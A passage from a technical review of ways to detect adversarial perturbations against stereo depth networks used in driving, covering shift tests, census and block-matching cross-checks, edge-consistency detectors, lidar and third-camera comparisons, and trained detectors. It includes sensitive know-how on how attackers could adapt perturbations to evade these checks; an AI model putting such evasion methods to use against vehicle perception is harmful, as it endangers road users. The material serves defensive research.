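Stochastic resonance does not itself detect attacks, but a defender could build a detector by comparing PSMNet's ordinary disparity map with the repaired one. The published errors set a minimum difference between the two maps. If one map is wrong by 63.97 pixels on average and the other by 17.98, they must differ by at least about 46 pixels on average. For the repeated attack at the two largest sizes, the minimums are 84 and 87 pixels. Such differences should be easy to detect if the two maps nearly agree on clean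 stereo pairs, which still has to be measured.

The guaranteed difference is smaller for weaker attacks, falling from 5.6 pixels at ε = 0.02 to 0.3 pixels at ε = 0.002 for the one-step attack. The actual difference could be larger, since two disparity maps can have the same average error and still differ.

The spread of the 25 realigned feature vectors at each position could provide a second alarm with almost no extra computation, because the defence already computes the vectors. However, shifted copies differ even without an attack. In an image classifier, apparently on clean images, the correlation between realigned and original features ranged from 0.59 to 0.88, depending on the layer. The alarm threshold would have to allow for this variation, and an attack might not increase the spread enough to cross it.

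### What a shift does to a repeating tile

No one appears to have published a shift test on a SUP, so the rest of this analysis is derived from how the perturbation and the networks work.

The defender receives images that already contain the perturbation, so shifting the right image also shifts the right tile. After a 10-pixel shift, the left and right tiles are misaligned by 10 pixels, and the attacker never optimised them for that arrangement. If the tile is 64 pixels wide, a 64-pixel shift moves each copy to where its neighbour was, so the two patterns line up exactly as before. Shifts of 64 pixels and its multiples are therefore unsuitable for a defender who relies on misalignment to weaken the attack.

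However, misalignment may have less effect than this suggests. PSMNet computes features for each view separately and compares them at every candidate disparity, so shifting the right image mostly shifts the whole cost volume, including any false matches, by the same amount. If a SUP creates a false match at 50 pixels, a 2-pixel shift moves it to 52, and the sweep gives the attacked pixel a confidence near 1. If the SUP only weakens the true match and the network outputs 50 because of its training, that output may not change with the shift, and the sweep could flag it. The sweep may work better on AANet, whose aggregation treats each candidate disparity as a separate channel and so depends more on the absolute disparity.

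Shifts of one or two pixels could still disturb the attack by changing how the tile aligns with PSMNet's four-pixel feature grid. Berger and colleagues optimised the tile only at positions 64 pixels apart. Because 64 is a multiple of 4, every copy had the same alignment with the grid, and they did not optimise the tile for other alignments. An attacker could fix this by averaging the gradient over several shifts. With all five shifts of the sweep, optimisation would take about five times as long, or up to 60 hours.

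The 64-pixel shift might expose the attack. If the tiles match falsely at a disparity of 50 pixels, they also match at 114 and at −14, which is outside the search range. Shifting the right image by 64 pixels moves these matches to 114, 178 and 50, so 50 and 114 are available again. The network might then output 50 in both runs, whereas a real background would move from 2 pixels to 66. But large shifts also cause errors. In a three-run sweep on clean pairs, Lee and colleagues found that increasing the shift from 1 pixel to 8 worsened the score from 0.55% to 0.70%. A 64-pixel shift would also remove a tenth of an image 640 pixels wide.

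To test these predictions, a researcher could add AANet's SUP to the 40 KITTI validation pairs, shift the right images by every amount from 0 to 128 pixels, and subtract the shift from the output before measuring the D1 error. If misalignment weakens the attack, the error should fall at intermediate shifts and rise again at 64 pixels, or not until 128 pixels with a 128-pixel tile. If the error stays high throughout, the false disparities move with the images, and they would score as sound matches in the sweep. Shifting clean pairs by the same amounts would show how much of the error comes from shifting alone.

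## Comparing the network with a hand-designed matcher

A shift test reruns the attacked network, so a false match that moves with the images can pass the test. A hand-designed matcher provides a separate disparity estimate, using fixed rules instead of trained weights, and the attacker did not design the perturbation against it. The cross-check runs this matcher alongside the network and flags every pixel where the two disparities differ by more than a few pixels. If the flagged share of a frame is far above its usual level, the system raises an alarm.

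Roboticists already use disagreement to detect ordinary failures. *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (2021) describes a monitor that uses stereo disparity to predict where an object detected in one camera's view should appear in the other, then checks whether the object detector finds it there. No published study appears to have measured how often a stereo network and a hand-designed matcher disagree under a stereoscopic universal perturbation (SUP).

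The cross-check can catch errors that the photometric check misses, because a second matcher can find a better-looking match even when the network's own match looks good enough to pass the photometric check.

### Block matching and the census transform

Block matching compares small windows. For each pixel and each candidate disparity d, it computes the mean absolute difference between a window in the left image and the window d columns further left in the right one:

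m(d) = (1/N) · Σ | x_L(q) − x_R(q − d) |

The sum runs over the N pixels q of the window, and the matcher chooses the disparity with the lowest m. Hirschmüller and Scharstein (2008), in *Evaluation of Stereo Matching Costs on Images with Radiometric Differences*, used 9 × 9 pixel windows. They then discarded matches that failed the left-right check, removed isolated patches of fewer than 160 pixels and filled the gaps from the neighbouring background.

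The census transform discards brightness values and keeps only their order. *Non-parametric Local Transforms for Computing Visual Correspondence* (Zabih and Woodfill, 1994) introduced it to improve matching near the edges of objects. It replaces each pixel with a string of bits, one for each neighbour in a window. In the version that later stereo networks use, a bit is 1 if the neighbour is at least as bright as the centre pixel and 0 if it is darker. If the centre has brightness 64 and its eight neighbours have 124, 74, 32, 124, 18, 157, 116 and 84, the string is 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1. The mismatch between a left pixel and a right pixel is the Hamming distance between their strings, which is the number of bits that differ.

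If a camera records everything 10% brighter, the pixels keep the same order of brightness, so the exposure difference that triggers the photometric check doesn't affect the census transform. Hirschmüller and Scharstein compared 15 matching costs under changes of exposure, lighting and noise, and found that census was the most robust overall.

### How far a perturbation can move either matcher

A census bit depends on the difference between two pixels in the same image. Each pixel changes by at most ε, so the difference changes by at most 2ε, and the bit can't flip if the two intensities differ by more than 2ε. Cheng, Wu and Healey (2022) state this bound in *Revisiting Non-Parametric Matching Cost Volumes for Robust and Generalizable Stereo Matching*. At ε = 0.02, the bound is 0.04, or about 10 grey levels. In the example above, only the bit for the neighbour with brightness 74 can flip,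 and that neighbour's difference from the centre is barely within the bound.

Similar reasoning gives a bound for block matching, though it is a calculation, not a published result. Like the photometric residual, m(d) changes by at most 2ε. In the worst case, the best candidate's mean rises by 2ε and the runner-up's falls by 2ε, so the matcher's choice can't change if the best candidate leads by more than 4ε. At ε = 0.02, that lead is 0.08, or about 20 levels.

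| Perturbation size (ε) | Smallest safe difference for a census bit (2ε) | Smallest safe lead for a block matcher (4ε) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 2.6 levels | 5.1 levels |
| 0.02 | 10.2 levels | 20.4 levels |
| 0.03 | 15.3 levels | 30.6 levels |
| 0.06 | 30.6 levels | 61.2 levels |

Both bounds cover universal perturbations, image-specific ones and adaptive attacks, because they depend only on the size of the change.

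A lead of 20 levels over every other candidate is rare, since a disparity one pixel away from the true one usually fits almost as well. A defender can relax the requirement by comparing the best candidate only with those more than 3 pixels away. If the best candidate leads all of them by more than 4ε, the perturbation can't move the matcher's choice by more than 3 pixels. In the textured row with brightnesses 20, 90, 40 and 160, a shift of one place gives a mean difference of 80 levels, four times the required lead.

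In census matching, a position is fragile for a candidate disparity if, in either of the two windows compared, the neighbour at that position is within 2ε of the centre pixel's intensity. The perturbation can change the candidate's Hamming distance by at most its number of fragile positions. The best candidate therefore stays ahead of a rival if its Hamming distance is lower by more than the sum of the two candidates' fragile counts.

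A car receives only the perturbed images, but the clean images lie within ε of them, so the bounds also apply in reverse. If the lead in the received pair is more than 4ε, the block matcher would have made the same choice on the clean pair. The defender can check this in every frame and ignore the matcher wherever the lead is too small. However, the attack may have reduced the lead by up to 4ε, so only pixels with a clean lead above 8ε, about 41 levels, are certain to pass. Pixels can also pass when the matcher's choice on the clean pair was wrong.

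A SUP probably can't use the full 4ε. At the true match, the clean residuals are near zero, so any difference between the two patterns raises the mean, by up to 2ε. At a textured false match, a fixed pattern should raise about as many residuals as it lowers, so the mean should barely fall. On strong texture, a lead of somewhat more than 2ε may be enough in practice for the true match to keep the lower mean.

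### Blank surfaces

Neither bound helps much where the scene has little texture. In the example Zabih and Woodfill use to illustrate their transform, the centre pixel has brightness 128 and seven of its eight neighbours lie between 126 and 131, while the eighth varies. Lowering the centre pixel by 5 levels flips the bits for four of those seven neighbours, and raising it by 5 flips the other three. They note that the transform depends heavily on the centre pixel because every comparison uses it.

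Census may agree with the attacked network on such surfaces. It ignores the size of a brightness difference, so on an evenly grey sky, a pattern with an amplitude of 1 grey level produces the same bits as the same pattern with an amplitude of 100. After an attacker adds a SUP, the bits in the sky depend mostly on v_L in the left image and v_R in the right. If the SUP works by creating a false match at a disparity of 50 pixels, a census matcher could find the same match. If the two patterns don't resemble each other, its output in the sky would be close to random.

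A tolerance for small differences would make the matcher less sensitive to faint patterns. Hirschmüller and Scharstein tested this idea on the related rank transform, which counts the neighbours darker than the centre. Their "soft" version replaces the sharp switch from 0 to 1 with a gradual one over differences of up to 8 levels either way, and its output was clearly less noisy in blank areas. An attacker who can change differences by 10 levels could still change many of these values substantially. A stricter matcher would treat every neighbour within 10 levels of the centre as undetermined and give no estimate where too few other neighbours remain, but this would leave sky and blank walls without a second estimate.

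### A stereo network built on the census transform

Cheng, Wu and Healey used census to make the network itself harder to attack. Their 2022 paper extends the 2021 version, which introduced both the network and the attack that adds the same amount to the two pixels of each true match. If P is the perturbation and D the true disparity, the attacked images are

x_L(i, j) + P(i, j − D) and x_R(i, j) + P(i, j)

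The attack doesn't change left pixels that the right camera can't see. Cheng and colleagues argue that a network that had really learned to match pixels should perform better on the attacked images, because the attack adds the same perturbation to both pixels in each true pair.

They tested this on the central 240 × 384 pixels of 200 KITTI 2015 images, using 20 gradient steps. The networks had seen some of these images in training, which helps explain the very low errors without an attack. The table gives the share of pixels whose disparity is off by more than 3 pixels, a measure close to the D1 error. The "consistent" attack satisfies the constraint above, while the unconstrained attack can change each view freely.

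| Network | No attack | Consistent, ε = 0.03 | Consistent, ε = 0.06 | Unconstrained, ε = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSMNet | 0.16% | 54.80% | 83.68% | 89.91% |
| GANet | 0.10% | 29.94% | 68.70% | 79.11% |
| LEAStereo | 0.42% | 29.09% | 63.61% | 64.31% |
| Census network without context | 0.32% | 2.46% | 8.05% | 16.30% |
| Census network | 0.27% | 3.75% | 6.17% | 11.29% |

For matching, the census network compares census strings instead of learned features. It does this at nine window sizes, from 3 to 11 pixels, and passes the nine costs for each candidate disparity to a trained aggregation network. The full version also receives context features from the left image to help with blank and hidden regions.

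The results for the ordinary networks are weaker evidence about matching than they appear, because the constraint still let the attacker change parts of the right image that the left camera can't see, where no true match exists. When Cheng and colleagues excluded those parts too, PSMNet's error at ε = 0.03 fell from 54.80% to 5.12%, and the census network's fell from 3.75% to 0.75%. Much of the damage at that perturbation size therefore came from changes to those parts. At ε = 0.06, though, PSMNet still had an error of 30.08%, compared with 0.93% for the census network.

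Adversarial training also protected the ordinary networks well. After 20 passes over attacked KITTI images, PSMNet had an error of 4.14% under the unconstrained attack, compared with 11.29% for the census network without adversarial training. But the protection did not extend to small consistent patches. In ten scenes with such patches, PSMNet's error rose from 4.46% before retraining to 8.59% after, while the census network's was 0.85%. The census network with adversarial training did best on nearly every measure, though its accuracy on clean images fell slightly.

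Cheng and colleagues also ran a simpler experiment under the conditions where the 2ε bound is strongest. They placed a patch of random noise on a plain background, gave it a known disparity and attacked only the patch. At a disparity of 20 pixels, PSMNet's average error rose from 1.89 to 78.85 pixels, while the error of the census network without context stayed at about 0.05. With context, the census network's error rose from 0.36 to 3.12 pixels at the same disparity, and it reached 9.47 at a disparity of 140. The context features made the network less robust here but more robust on most of the KITTI measures, so their effect depends on the scene.

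None of these tests used a SUP. The closest test used the unconstrained attack, which fits its perturbation to each scene and should be harder to withstand than a fixed pair of the same size.

### A missing gradient can hide a weakness

The attacks on the census network may understate its errors. A tiny change to a pixel almost never flips a census bit, so the gradient through the comparison is zero and the attack can't use it to choose a perturbation. The 2021 version calls the network without context "unattackable" in this situation, but that applies only to gradient-based attacks. A perturbation that flips many bits may exist even if these attacks can't find it, a problem known as obfuscated gradients.

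Cheng and colleagues addressed it by attacking a smooth substitute. They replaced the test of whether a is greater than b with

sigmoid( C · (a − b) ), where C = 100,000

The sigmoid function rises smoothly from 0 to 1, so it has a gradient, and the large constant keeps its output close to either 0 or 1. All the errors in the KITTI table come from attacks that used this substitute. The table for SceneFlow, a synthetic dataset, also includes results without the substitute. It again shows the share of pixels whose disparity is wrong by more than 3 pixels.

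| Network and attack | No attack | ε = 0.03 | ε = 0.06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census network, exact comparison | 3.28% | 6.71% | 13.04% |
| Census network, smooth substitute | 3.28% | 25.67% | 41.37% |
| PSMNet | 5.36% | 30.75% | 51.13% |
| LEAStereo | 2.69% | 33.82% | 53.63% |

On SceneFlow, most of the census network's apparent advantage came from the missing gradient. The substitute gradient roughly quadrupled the network's error at ε = 0.03, bringing it close to PSMNet's. The version without context did better at ε = 0.06, with an error of 27.84%.

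An attacker could probably do better still, because the sigmoid used as a substitute is extremely steep. If intensities run from 0 to 1, a difference of one grey level becomes 392 inside the sigmoid, where the gradient is exactly zero in single precision. The attack therefore gets a gradient only from pairs of pixels that are almost equal, although at ε = 0.03 it could flip any bit whose two pixels differ by up to 15 levels.

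A standard alternative keeps the exact comparison when running the network and uses a smooth curve only to compute the gradient. Cheng and colleagues rejected it because the sigmoid's derivative is zero when its output is exactly 0 or 1. A less steep curve, evaluated at the actual intensity difference, would avoid that problem. Until someone runs such an attack, the published errors are best read as a lower bound on the error a determined attacker could cause.

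Another comparison in the 2022 paper shows why bounds on the matching costs don't protect the final disparity. Cheng and colleagues replaced the census costs with absolute differences at several window sizes. Each cost can change by at most 2ε, but the consistent attack at ε = 0.03 still gave an error of 18.20% on KITTI, compared with 15.23% for learned features and 3.75% for census. The trained aggregation stage can turn small changes in its input into large errors. They credit census's better result to its lack of a gradient, so it is unclear how much of the difference is real robustness.

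### Choosing the second matcher

The bound holds only for a bare block matcher, which makes many mistakes on unperturbed images. With clean-up steps, the best hand-designed methods that Hirschmüller and Scharstein tested were wrong by more than 1 pixel at about 3% of visible pixels on four indoor scenes, and at about 8% on six harder ones. The evidence for street scenes is indirect. *Stereo Matching by Training a Convolutional Neural Network to Compare Image Patches* (2015) uses a learned matching cost followed by conventional smoothing and clean-up, and removing all those later steps raised its error on KITTI 2015 from 3.25% to 13.38%.

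Suppose a bare matcher is wrong at 13% of pixels. On clean KITTI images, AANet's error is about 1.5%, so the two estimates would seriously disagree at up to about 15% of pixels. Under the SUP crafted for it at ε = 0.02, AANet is wrong at 48%. If the matcher's error stayed at 13%, at least 35% of pixels would be right in the matcher's estimate and wrong in the network's, which should be easy to detect. At ε = 0.005, AANet's error is under 8%, and the attack could be hard to distinguish from the matcher's ordinary mistakes. The matcher's error would also rise under attack, especially in the blank areas where the network fails. Foliage may be the most useful place to compare them, because it often has strong contrast and AANet was wrong at more than half of vegetation pixels under attack.

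Smoothing reduces false alarms but gives up the simple bound. Semi-global matching (SGM), a widely used hand-designed method, looks for the disparity map D that minimises

E(D) = Σ C(p, D_p) + P₁ · (number of one-pixel steps) + P₂ · (number of larger steps)

Here C(p, D_p) is the matching cost at pixel p, and the steps are differences in disparity between neighbouring pixels. P₂ is the larger penalty, so the method favours smooth surfaces. Smoothing can change the disparity of a pixel that had a secure match of its own, and errors on a blank wall could spread to the textured window frame beside it. One compromise is to compare the network with the smoothed map but count disagreements only at pixels where the matcher without smoothing has a lead of more than 4ε and agrees with the smoothed map.

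The census network could also be used for the comparison. It generalises better to unfamiliar scenes than ordinary networks do. After training only on synthetic scenes, it was wrong at 6.31% of KITTI 2015 pixels, compared with 31.55% for PSMNet. But its output has no proven bound, and an attacker who knows about it can optimise a perturbation against both networks together.

An ordinary stereo network would be a weak cross-check because SUPs transfer between learned networks. The same perturbation could fool both networks even if the attacker did not try to defeat the cross-check.

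Printed patches fall outside both bounds because their colours can differ from the original surface by any amount. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* shows that they can mislead traditional matchers too. When a pattern repeats exactly, testing the best match's lead over the second-best offers some protection, because the two score about the same and the block matcher abstains. This avoids false reassurance but leaves the board without a second depth estimate. The defender could treat a large nearby region where the matcher abstains as a reason for caution, though harmless repeating surfaces would also make it abstain.

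## Comparing edges in the image, the depth map and the object labels

A defender can check the network's disparities against object outlines as well as against a second matcher's disparities. The outline of a car usually appears as a change of colour in the image and as a step in the depth map. If another network labels each pixel by object type, the outline also appears as a boundary between "car" and "road". A perturbation that corrupts the depth map or the labels should make these edges line up less closely.

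Klingner, Ravi Kumar and colleagues built a detector on this idea in *Detecting Adversarial Perturbations in Multi-Task Perception* (2022). Their network takes a single image, so it estimates depth from what it learned in training instead of by matching two views. An encoder turns the image into features, which one decoder turns into a depth map and another into object labels. The depth decoder learned from KITTI video, and the label decoder from hand-labelled street scenes in the Cityscapes dataset.

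### Extracting and comparing the edges

The detector computes edges as differences between neighbouring pixels, once vertically and once horizontally:

- In the image, an edge is the absolute difference in colour, averaged over the three colour channels.
- In the depth map, it is the absolute difference in inverse depth, after dividing inverse depth by its average over the image.
- In the labels, it is 1 if the two pixels have different labels and 0 if they have the same one.

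Disparity is proportional to inverse depth, so a stereo system could use its disparity map directly. The horizontal depth edge would be

e(i, j) = | d(i, j) − d(i, j − 1) | / d̄

where d̄ is the average disparity in the image.

The detector then compares the three edge maps in pairs using structural similarity (SSIM), a standard measure of how alike two images are. For two small windows a and b,

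SSIM(a, b) = (2μ_a μ_b + c₁)(2σ_ab + c₂) / ((μ_a² + μ_b² + c₁)(σ_a² + σ_b² + c₂))

Here μ is a window's mean, σ² its variance and σ_ab the covariance of the two windows. The small constants c₁ and c₂ prevent division by zero. Identical windows score 1, and the detector averages the scores over the image.

Even clean images score well below 1. On KITTI, the average score was 0.36 for image and depth, 0.44 for labels and depth, and 0.21 for labels and image. Shadows and road markings create image edges where neither depth nor the object changes, so the detector has to look for a drop below the usual level.

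### The alarm rule and the training loss

Klingner and colleagues set a separate threshold for each of the three comparisons by choosing what fraction of clean images may score below it. The detector raises an alarm when at least two of the three scores are below their thresholds, so it can still catch an attack that one comparison misses.

To make a drop easier to notice, they also trained the network to produce edges that agree on clean images. The total loss is

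J = J_labels + J_depth + μ · (1 − S)

where S is the average SSIM over the three pairs and both edge directions, and μ = 0.003. Hard labels have no useful gradient, so this term uses the network's class probabilities instead.

The extra term raised the clean scores only slightly, for example from 0.34 to 0.36 for image and depth, but detection of a one-step attack at strength 8 on KITTI rose from 70% to 97%. The average relative depth error rose only from 9.9% to 10.1%. Improving one comparison alone was counterproductive, because a stronger term for image and depth raised that score to 0.52 but lowered the score for labels and depth from 0.41 to 0.24.

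### Detection rates

Klingner and colleagues tested the detector on 200 KITTI 2015 images, which they had also used to design it, and on 500 Cityscapes images. They set the false alarm rate to 5%. The table gives detection rates for random noise and for attacks with repeated gradient steps. Perturbation strength is a root mean square value, apparently on the 0-to-255 scale.

| Perturbation | KITTI, strength 4 | KITTI, strength 8 | KITTI, strength 16 | Cityscapes, strength 4 | Cityscapes, strength 8 |
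|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 49% | 96% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Attack on labels | 31% | 71% | 96% | 85% | 100% |
| Attack on depth | 16% | 64% | 100% | 75% | 100% |
| Attack on both | 26% | 74% | 98% | 84% | 100% |
| Attack on both and on the detector | 28% | 77% | 96% | 83% | 99% |

Attacks on depth were the hardest to detect at strengths 4 and 8. At ε = 0.02, the SUPs of Berger and colleagues change colour values by at most about 5 levels, which puts them in the range of strengths where the detector does poorly on KITTI. Klingner and colleagues acknowledge that repeated-step attacks at strength 4 or below can badly mislead the network without being detected.

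The detector flagged random noise at least as often as the attacks in every column, so part of its signal may come from the image instead of from damage to the outputs. Noise of a few levels creates faint edges on a blank wall. Because two of the three comparisons use image edges, these are enough to trigger an alarm even if depth and labels are both correct. A SUP would also add faint edges, which should help to detect it, but harmless sensor noise at night would add them too and cause false alarms. Reporting the comparison between labels and depth separately would show how much of the signal comes from the outputs.

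A false alarm rate of 5% means 1,800 false alarms an hour at 10 frames a second. Stronger attacks can be detected with fewer false alarms. For a one-step attack on the labels at strength 16, one threshold caught every attacked KITTI image without a false alarm. But the test used only 200 clean images, so the actual false alarm rate could still be about 1.5%, or 540 false alarms an hour. At strength 4, catching about 90% of the attacks required a false alarm rate of 20%.

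### Attacks on both outputs and on the detector

To attack both tasks at once, Klingner and colleagues maximised the sum of the depth and label losses. They then gave the attacker knowledge of the detector by subtracting a multiple of the edge-consistency loss, which rewards perturbations that keep the edges aligned:

J_attack = J_depth + J_labels − λ · (1 − S)

Detection rates hardly changed when λ was 0.01 or 1, and Klingner and colleagues conclude that the detector "cannot be fooled even if the attacker has white box knowledge". They suggest that damaging the outputs conflicts with keeping their edges consistent.

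The conclusion is stronger than the evidence. A large enough λ should make the attack more consistent but less damaging, and the detection rate should fall. It didn't fall at either value, which suggests that the extra term had little influence on the perturbation. A more convincing test would increase λ until the attack escaped detection and then measure the remaining depth error. Another attack, designed to mislead a network and its detector together, did somewhat better. The detector caught 62% of its KITTI images at strength 8, compared with 71% for the ordinary attack on the labels.

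None of these tests used a universal perturbation. In *Adversarial Attacks on Monocular Depth Estimation*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020) made universal perturbations for single-image depth and strengthened them by attacking several tasks at once. An attacker could therefore try to build one fixed pattern against both outputs of a multi-task network, but it is unknown how often the edge detector would catch it.

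### Correct outlines at the wrong distance

The edge comparison is easy to add to a stereo system, takes almost no computing time, and may not need object labels. On Cityscapes, a version that compared only image and depth edges caught 97% of one-step attacks at strength 4, compared with 100% for the full detector. These rates may not carry over to stereo, because a stereo network makes different errors from a network that sees one image.

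A more basic problem is that an attack can change an object's estimated depth while preserving its outline. Cars and people kept their shapes under Wong and colleagues' strongest attacks. They attribute this to texture, which still gives such objects distinctive matches, while the network's learned smoothing fills in the wrong disparity. The edges in the image, the depth map and the labels can then agree even though the estimated distance to the car is wrong.

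If an attack triples every disparity, every object appears at a third of its true distance. The average disparity also triples, so the normalised depth edges stay the same and the alarm can't respond to the change in depth. Dividing by the average makes sense when depth is estimated from a single image, which doesn't fix the overall scale of a scene. Stereo does fix the scale, so a defender could leave this step out.

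Without normalisation, however, the detector misses an attack that adds the same disparity everywhere. For example, an attack might add 30 pixels to both a car with a disparity of 40 pixels and the background behind it at 10. With KITTI's cameras at full width, the car moves from 9.7 metres to 5.6 and the background from 39 metres to 9.7, but the step between them is still 30 pixels. The normalised version would respond, because if the average disparity rises from 15 pixels to 45, every normalised edge shrinks to a third of its size. Running both versions would cover both cases in principle, but average disparity also varies between ordinary scenes, so smaller changes could go unnoticed.

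SUPs may be easier to detect than the attacks of Wong and colleagues, because they mostly corrupt the disparities of large surfaces and change those of cars less. If the background behind a car moves from 2 pixels of disparity to 50 while the car stays at 40, the step at the car's outline shrinks from 38 pixels to 10 and changes direction. Uneven false disparities in the sky would also create depth edges with no matching edges in the image or the labels. Nobody appears to have computed edge consistency for stereo maps under either attack.

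Klingner and colleagues suggest running the detector on separate parts of the image to catch local attacks. This would suit attacks that use printed boards or camouflaged cars. If the camouflage removes a car from the depth map but a labelling network still recognises the car, the labels would contain an outline that the depth map lacks.

### Checking depth against what the labels mean

Labels can reveal errors that leave the edges intact, because some object types limit the possible depth. Sky should have a disparity near zero, and AANet's SUP does the most damage there. A rule that flags any large area of sky with a disparity above, say, 5 pixels could catch this even on a featureless sky, where the photometric check has almost no signal. Networks trained on KITTI have little reference depth for sky, so they may make mistakes there even without an attack, and the defender would have to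 measure those mistakes before using the rule.

Roads give a similar test. On a flat road, disparity increases in proportion to the distance below the horizon in the image:

d = (B / h) · (row − horizon row)

where B is the separation of the cameras and h their height above the road. With B = 0.54 metres and h = 1.65 metres, road 100 rows below the horizon should have a disparity of about 33 pixels, at a distance of about 12 metres. An attack that adds 30 pixels to the whole map would violate this rule even though it preserves every outline. Hills and a pitching car also shift the road's disparity, so the tolerance can't be very tight.

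These rules are derived and have not been tested as detectors. They depend on the labels staying correct under attack. A separate labelling network is preferable to one that shares an encoder with the depth network, because damage to shared features can affect both outputs. An adaptive attacker could also target the labels, for instance by changing "sky" to "building", or keep the depth errors away from sky and road.

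### Lidar and a third camera

A laser scanner (lidar) measures distance directly, and perturbing the camera images can't alter its readings. In *Detecting and Identifying Optical Signal Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) compared lidar with PSMNet's stereo output. They converted each lidar distance into a disparity, projected it onto the left image and counted a disagreement when the lidar and stereo disparities differed by more than 3 pixels and by more than 5% of the smaller one. The system raises an alarm when the share of disagreeing pixels exceeds a threshold set on clean data.

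The test used 1,000 sets of KITTI recordings. The attacks were simulated laser glare on the cameras and false objects in the lidar data, not adversarial perturbations. The share of disagreeing pixels was mostly below 20% on clean recordings and mostly above 25% under attack. With the false alarm rate set to 1%, the average detection rate was 99.89%.

The score is almost the same as the D1 error, which KITTI also measures against laser data, so the published SUP results give a rough idea of how this detector would perform. At ε = 0.02, all three networks have errors of at least 48%, far above the normal range. At ε = 0.005, PSMNet's 29% is borderline, while the other two networks' errors of 8% to 9% would be indistinguishable from ordinary disagreements. Networks retrained on SUPs had errors of 26% to 36% under new SUPs, which would also be near the threshold.

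Small attacked areas are also hard to detect. Zhang and colleagues detected few attacks when glare covered 5% to 15% of one camera's image, but over 90% when it covered 24%. Comparing lidar and stereo separately for each object would be more suitable for printed boards.

A third camera can replace the lidar. Zhang and colleagues ran PSMNet on two pairs of cameras that shared one reference camera, rescaled the disparities to account for the different distances between the cameras in each pair, and compared the resulting maps. On clean images, the disagreement between the maps was nearly always below 10%. The detection rate was 99.97% at a false alarm rate of 1%.

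This arrangement could detect a SUP even if the perturbation misleads both pairs. Doubling the distance between the cameras doubles every true disparity, but a false match created by a fixed pattern might keep a disparity of 50 pixels. After rescaling, that disparity would be 50 pixels in one map and 25 in the other. An attacker who knows the camera layout could design the third camera's pattern to remove this difference.

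Identifying which sensors were attacked takes more sensors than detecting an attack. If three sensors agree, the method treats all of them as sound. If they disagree, at least one is compromised, and comparisons with other sensors narrow down which. With one lidar and n cameras, the method can identify up to n − 2 attacked sensors. A SUP affects two cameras, so the vehicle would need at least four cameras and a lidar to identify both.

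In *Improving Online Performance Prediction for Semantic Segmentation* (2021), Klingner, Bär and colleagues use lidar to estimate how accurate the object labels are in each frame, instead of raising an alarm. They measure the share of pixels whose depth, predicted from a single image, is within a factor of 1.25 of the lidar distance. A quadratic formula, calibrated on images with noise and adversarial perturbations, converts that share into an estimate of label accuracy. A planner could use a similar estimate to rely less on stereo as its agreement with lidar falls.

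Wong and colleagues argue that corrupted disparities won't cause an autonomous vehicle to fail, because it can get depth from its range sensors, but that depends on how the vehicle combines stereo depth with those sensors' measurements. *Optical Lens Attack on Deep Learning Based Monocular Depth Estimation* (2024), which describes an attack on single-image depth, acknowledges that lidar and radar can defeat the attack, but that accuracy may still suffer if the vehicle merges camera depth with the other measurements. Many robots and cheaper vehicles also use stereo because they have no lidar.

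### Comparing depth with earlier frames

A moving vehicle can check stereo depth against its own motion, because a stationary object straight ahead should come closer by exactly the distance the car travels. A limited search found no detector that compares stereo depth with earlier frames and reports a detection rate under attack.

This could reveal even a SUP that causes no sudden jump in depth. Suppose the network places a distant tree 8 metres ahead. If the tree is still ahead of the car a second later, after the car has travelled 30 metres, the estimate must have been wrong. The detector has to follow the tree from frame to frame, because the correct depth at a fixed pixel can stay constant, as it does on a flat road. It also has to exclude moving vehicles, and it doesn't work on blank sky or when the car is standing still.

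## Detectors trained to recognise perturbed images

Each check described so far compares two pieces of evidence that should agree, chosen in advance by an engineer. A trained detector does not require this choice. Its designers perturb copies of clean images and train a second model to distinguish the copies from the originals. Nobody appears to have published a detector trained on SUPs, so the evidence comes from image classification and one study of optical flow.

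### A small network that reads the hidden layers

In *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017) attached a small convolutional network, the detector, to a hidden layer of an image classifier. They trained the classifier and froze its weights, then attacked every training image and trained the detector to output the probability that an image had been attacked. On CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 pixel photographs in ten classes, this gave 45,000 clean images and 45,000 attacked ones. For most attacks, the detector worked best on a middle layer, where the features are fairly abstract but still have full spatial resolution.

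Half the test images were clean and half were attacked, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The detector's accuracy was above 80% for every attack that reduced the classifier's accuracy below 30%, and above 90% for those that reduced it below 10%. These results only loosely constrain the false alarm rate, because 90% accuracy on a half-clean set is compatible with any rate from 0 to 20%.

Results on unseen attacks depended on which attack the detector had trained on. With larger photographs from ten ImageNet classes, a detector trained on one-step perturbations was 89% accurate on new images with the same attack and 84% on a version that repeats the step. Its accuracy fell to 61% on DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest total change that alters the label. A detector trained on a version of DeepFool that minimises the largest change to any colour value was at least 81% accurate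 on all five attacks. On CIFAR-10, detectors trained on weak perturbations also recognised stronger ones reasonably well, but the reverse was not true. For stereo, this would favour training on faint SUPs, at about ε = 0.005, instead of only on the strongest.

Metzen and colleagues also tested the detector against an informed attacker. The detector's accuracy fell close to 50%, and the classifier's fell below 30%. They then retrained the detector on such attacks, generating new ones throughout training, and its accuracy stayed above 70%.

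### A detector built for universal perturbations

Akhtar, Liu and Mian (2017), in *Defense against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, built a detector specifically for fixed patterns. It has three stages:

1. A repair network R takes the image I and outputs a cleaned copy.
2. The detector subtracts the copy from the original, converts the difference to grey and applies the discrete cosine transform. The transform expresses an image as a sum of wave patterns, from broad to fine, and gives the strength of each as a coefficient.
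3. A support vector machine, which learns a boundary between two groups of examples, classifies the logarithms of the coefficients' sizes as clean or perturbed.

In symbols, the decision is

D(I) = SVM( log | DCT( I − R(I) ) | )

If the detector flags the image, the classifier receives the repaired copy. Otherwise it receives the unrepaired image, because unnecessary repair sometimes lowered the classifier's accuracy by 1% to 2%. The repair network learned to produce images that the classifier labels the same way as the clean versions.

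For each of three classifiers, Akhtar and colleagues computed 50 universal perturbations. In half of them, they limited the largest change to 10 grey levels, about twice the limit for the strongest SUPs. In the other half, they limited the total size, which is the square root of the sum of all squared changes. From each half, they used 20 for training and kept 5 for testing. They randomly combined the 20 to enlarge the training set to 250 patterns, which they added to about half of 200,000 image crops. The test used 10,000 new images and only the 5 unseen patterns. The table gives the detector's accuracy when about half the test images were perturbed.

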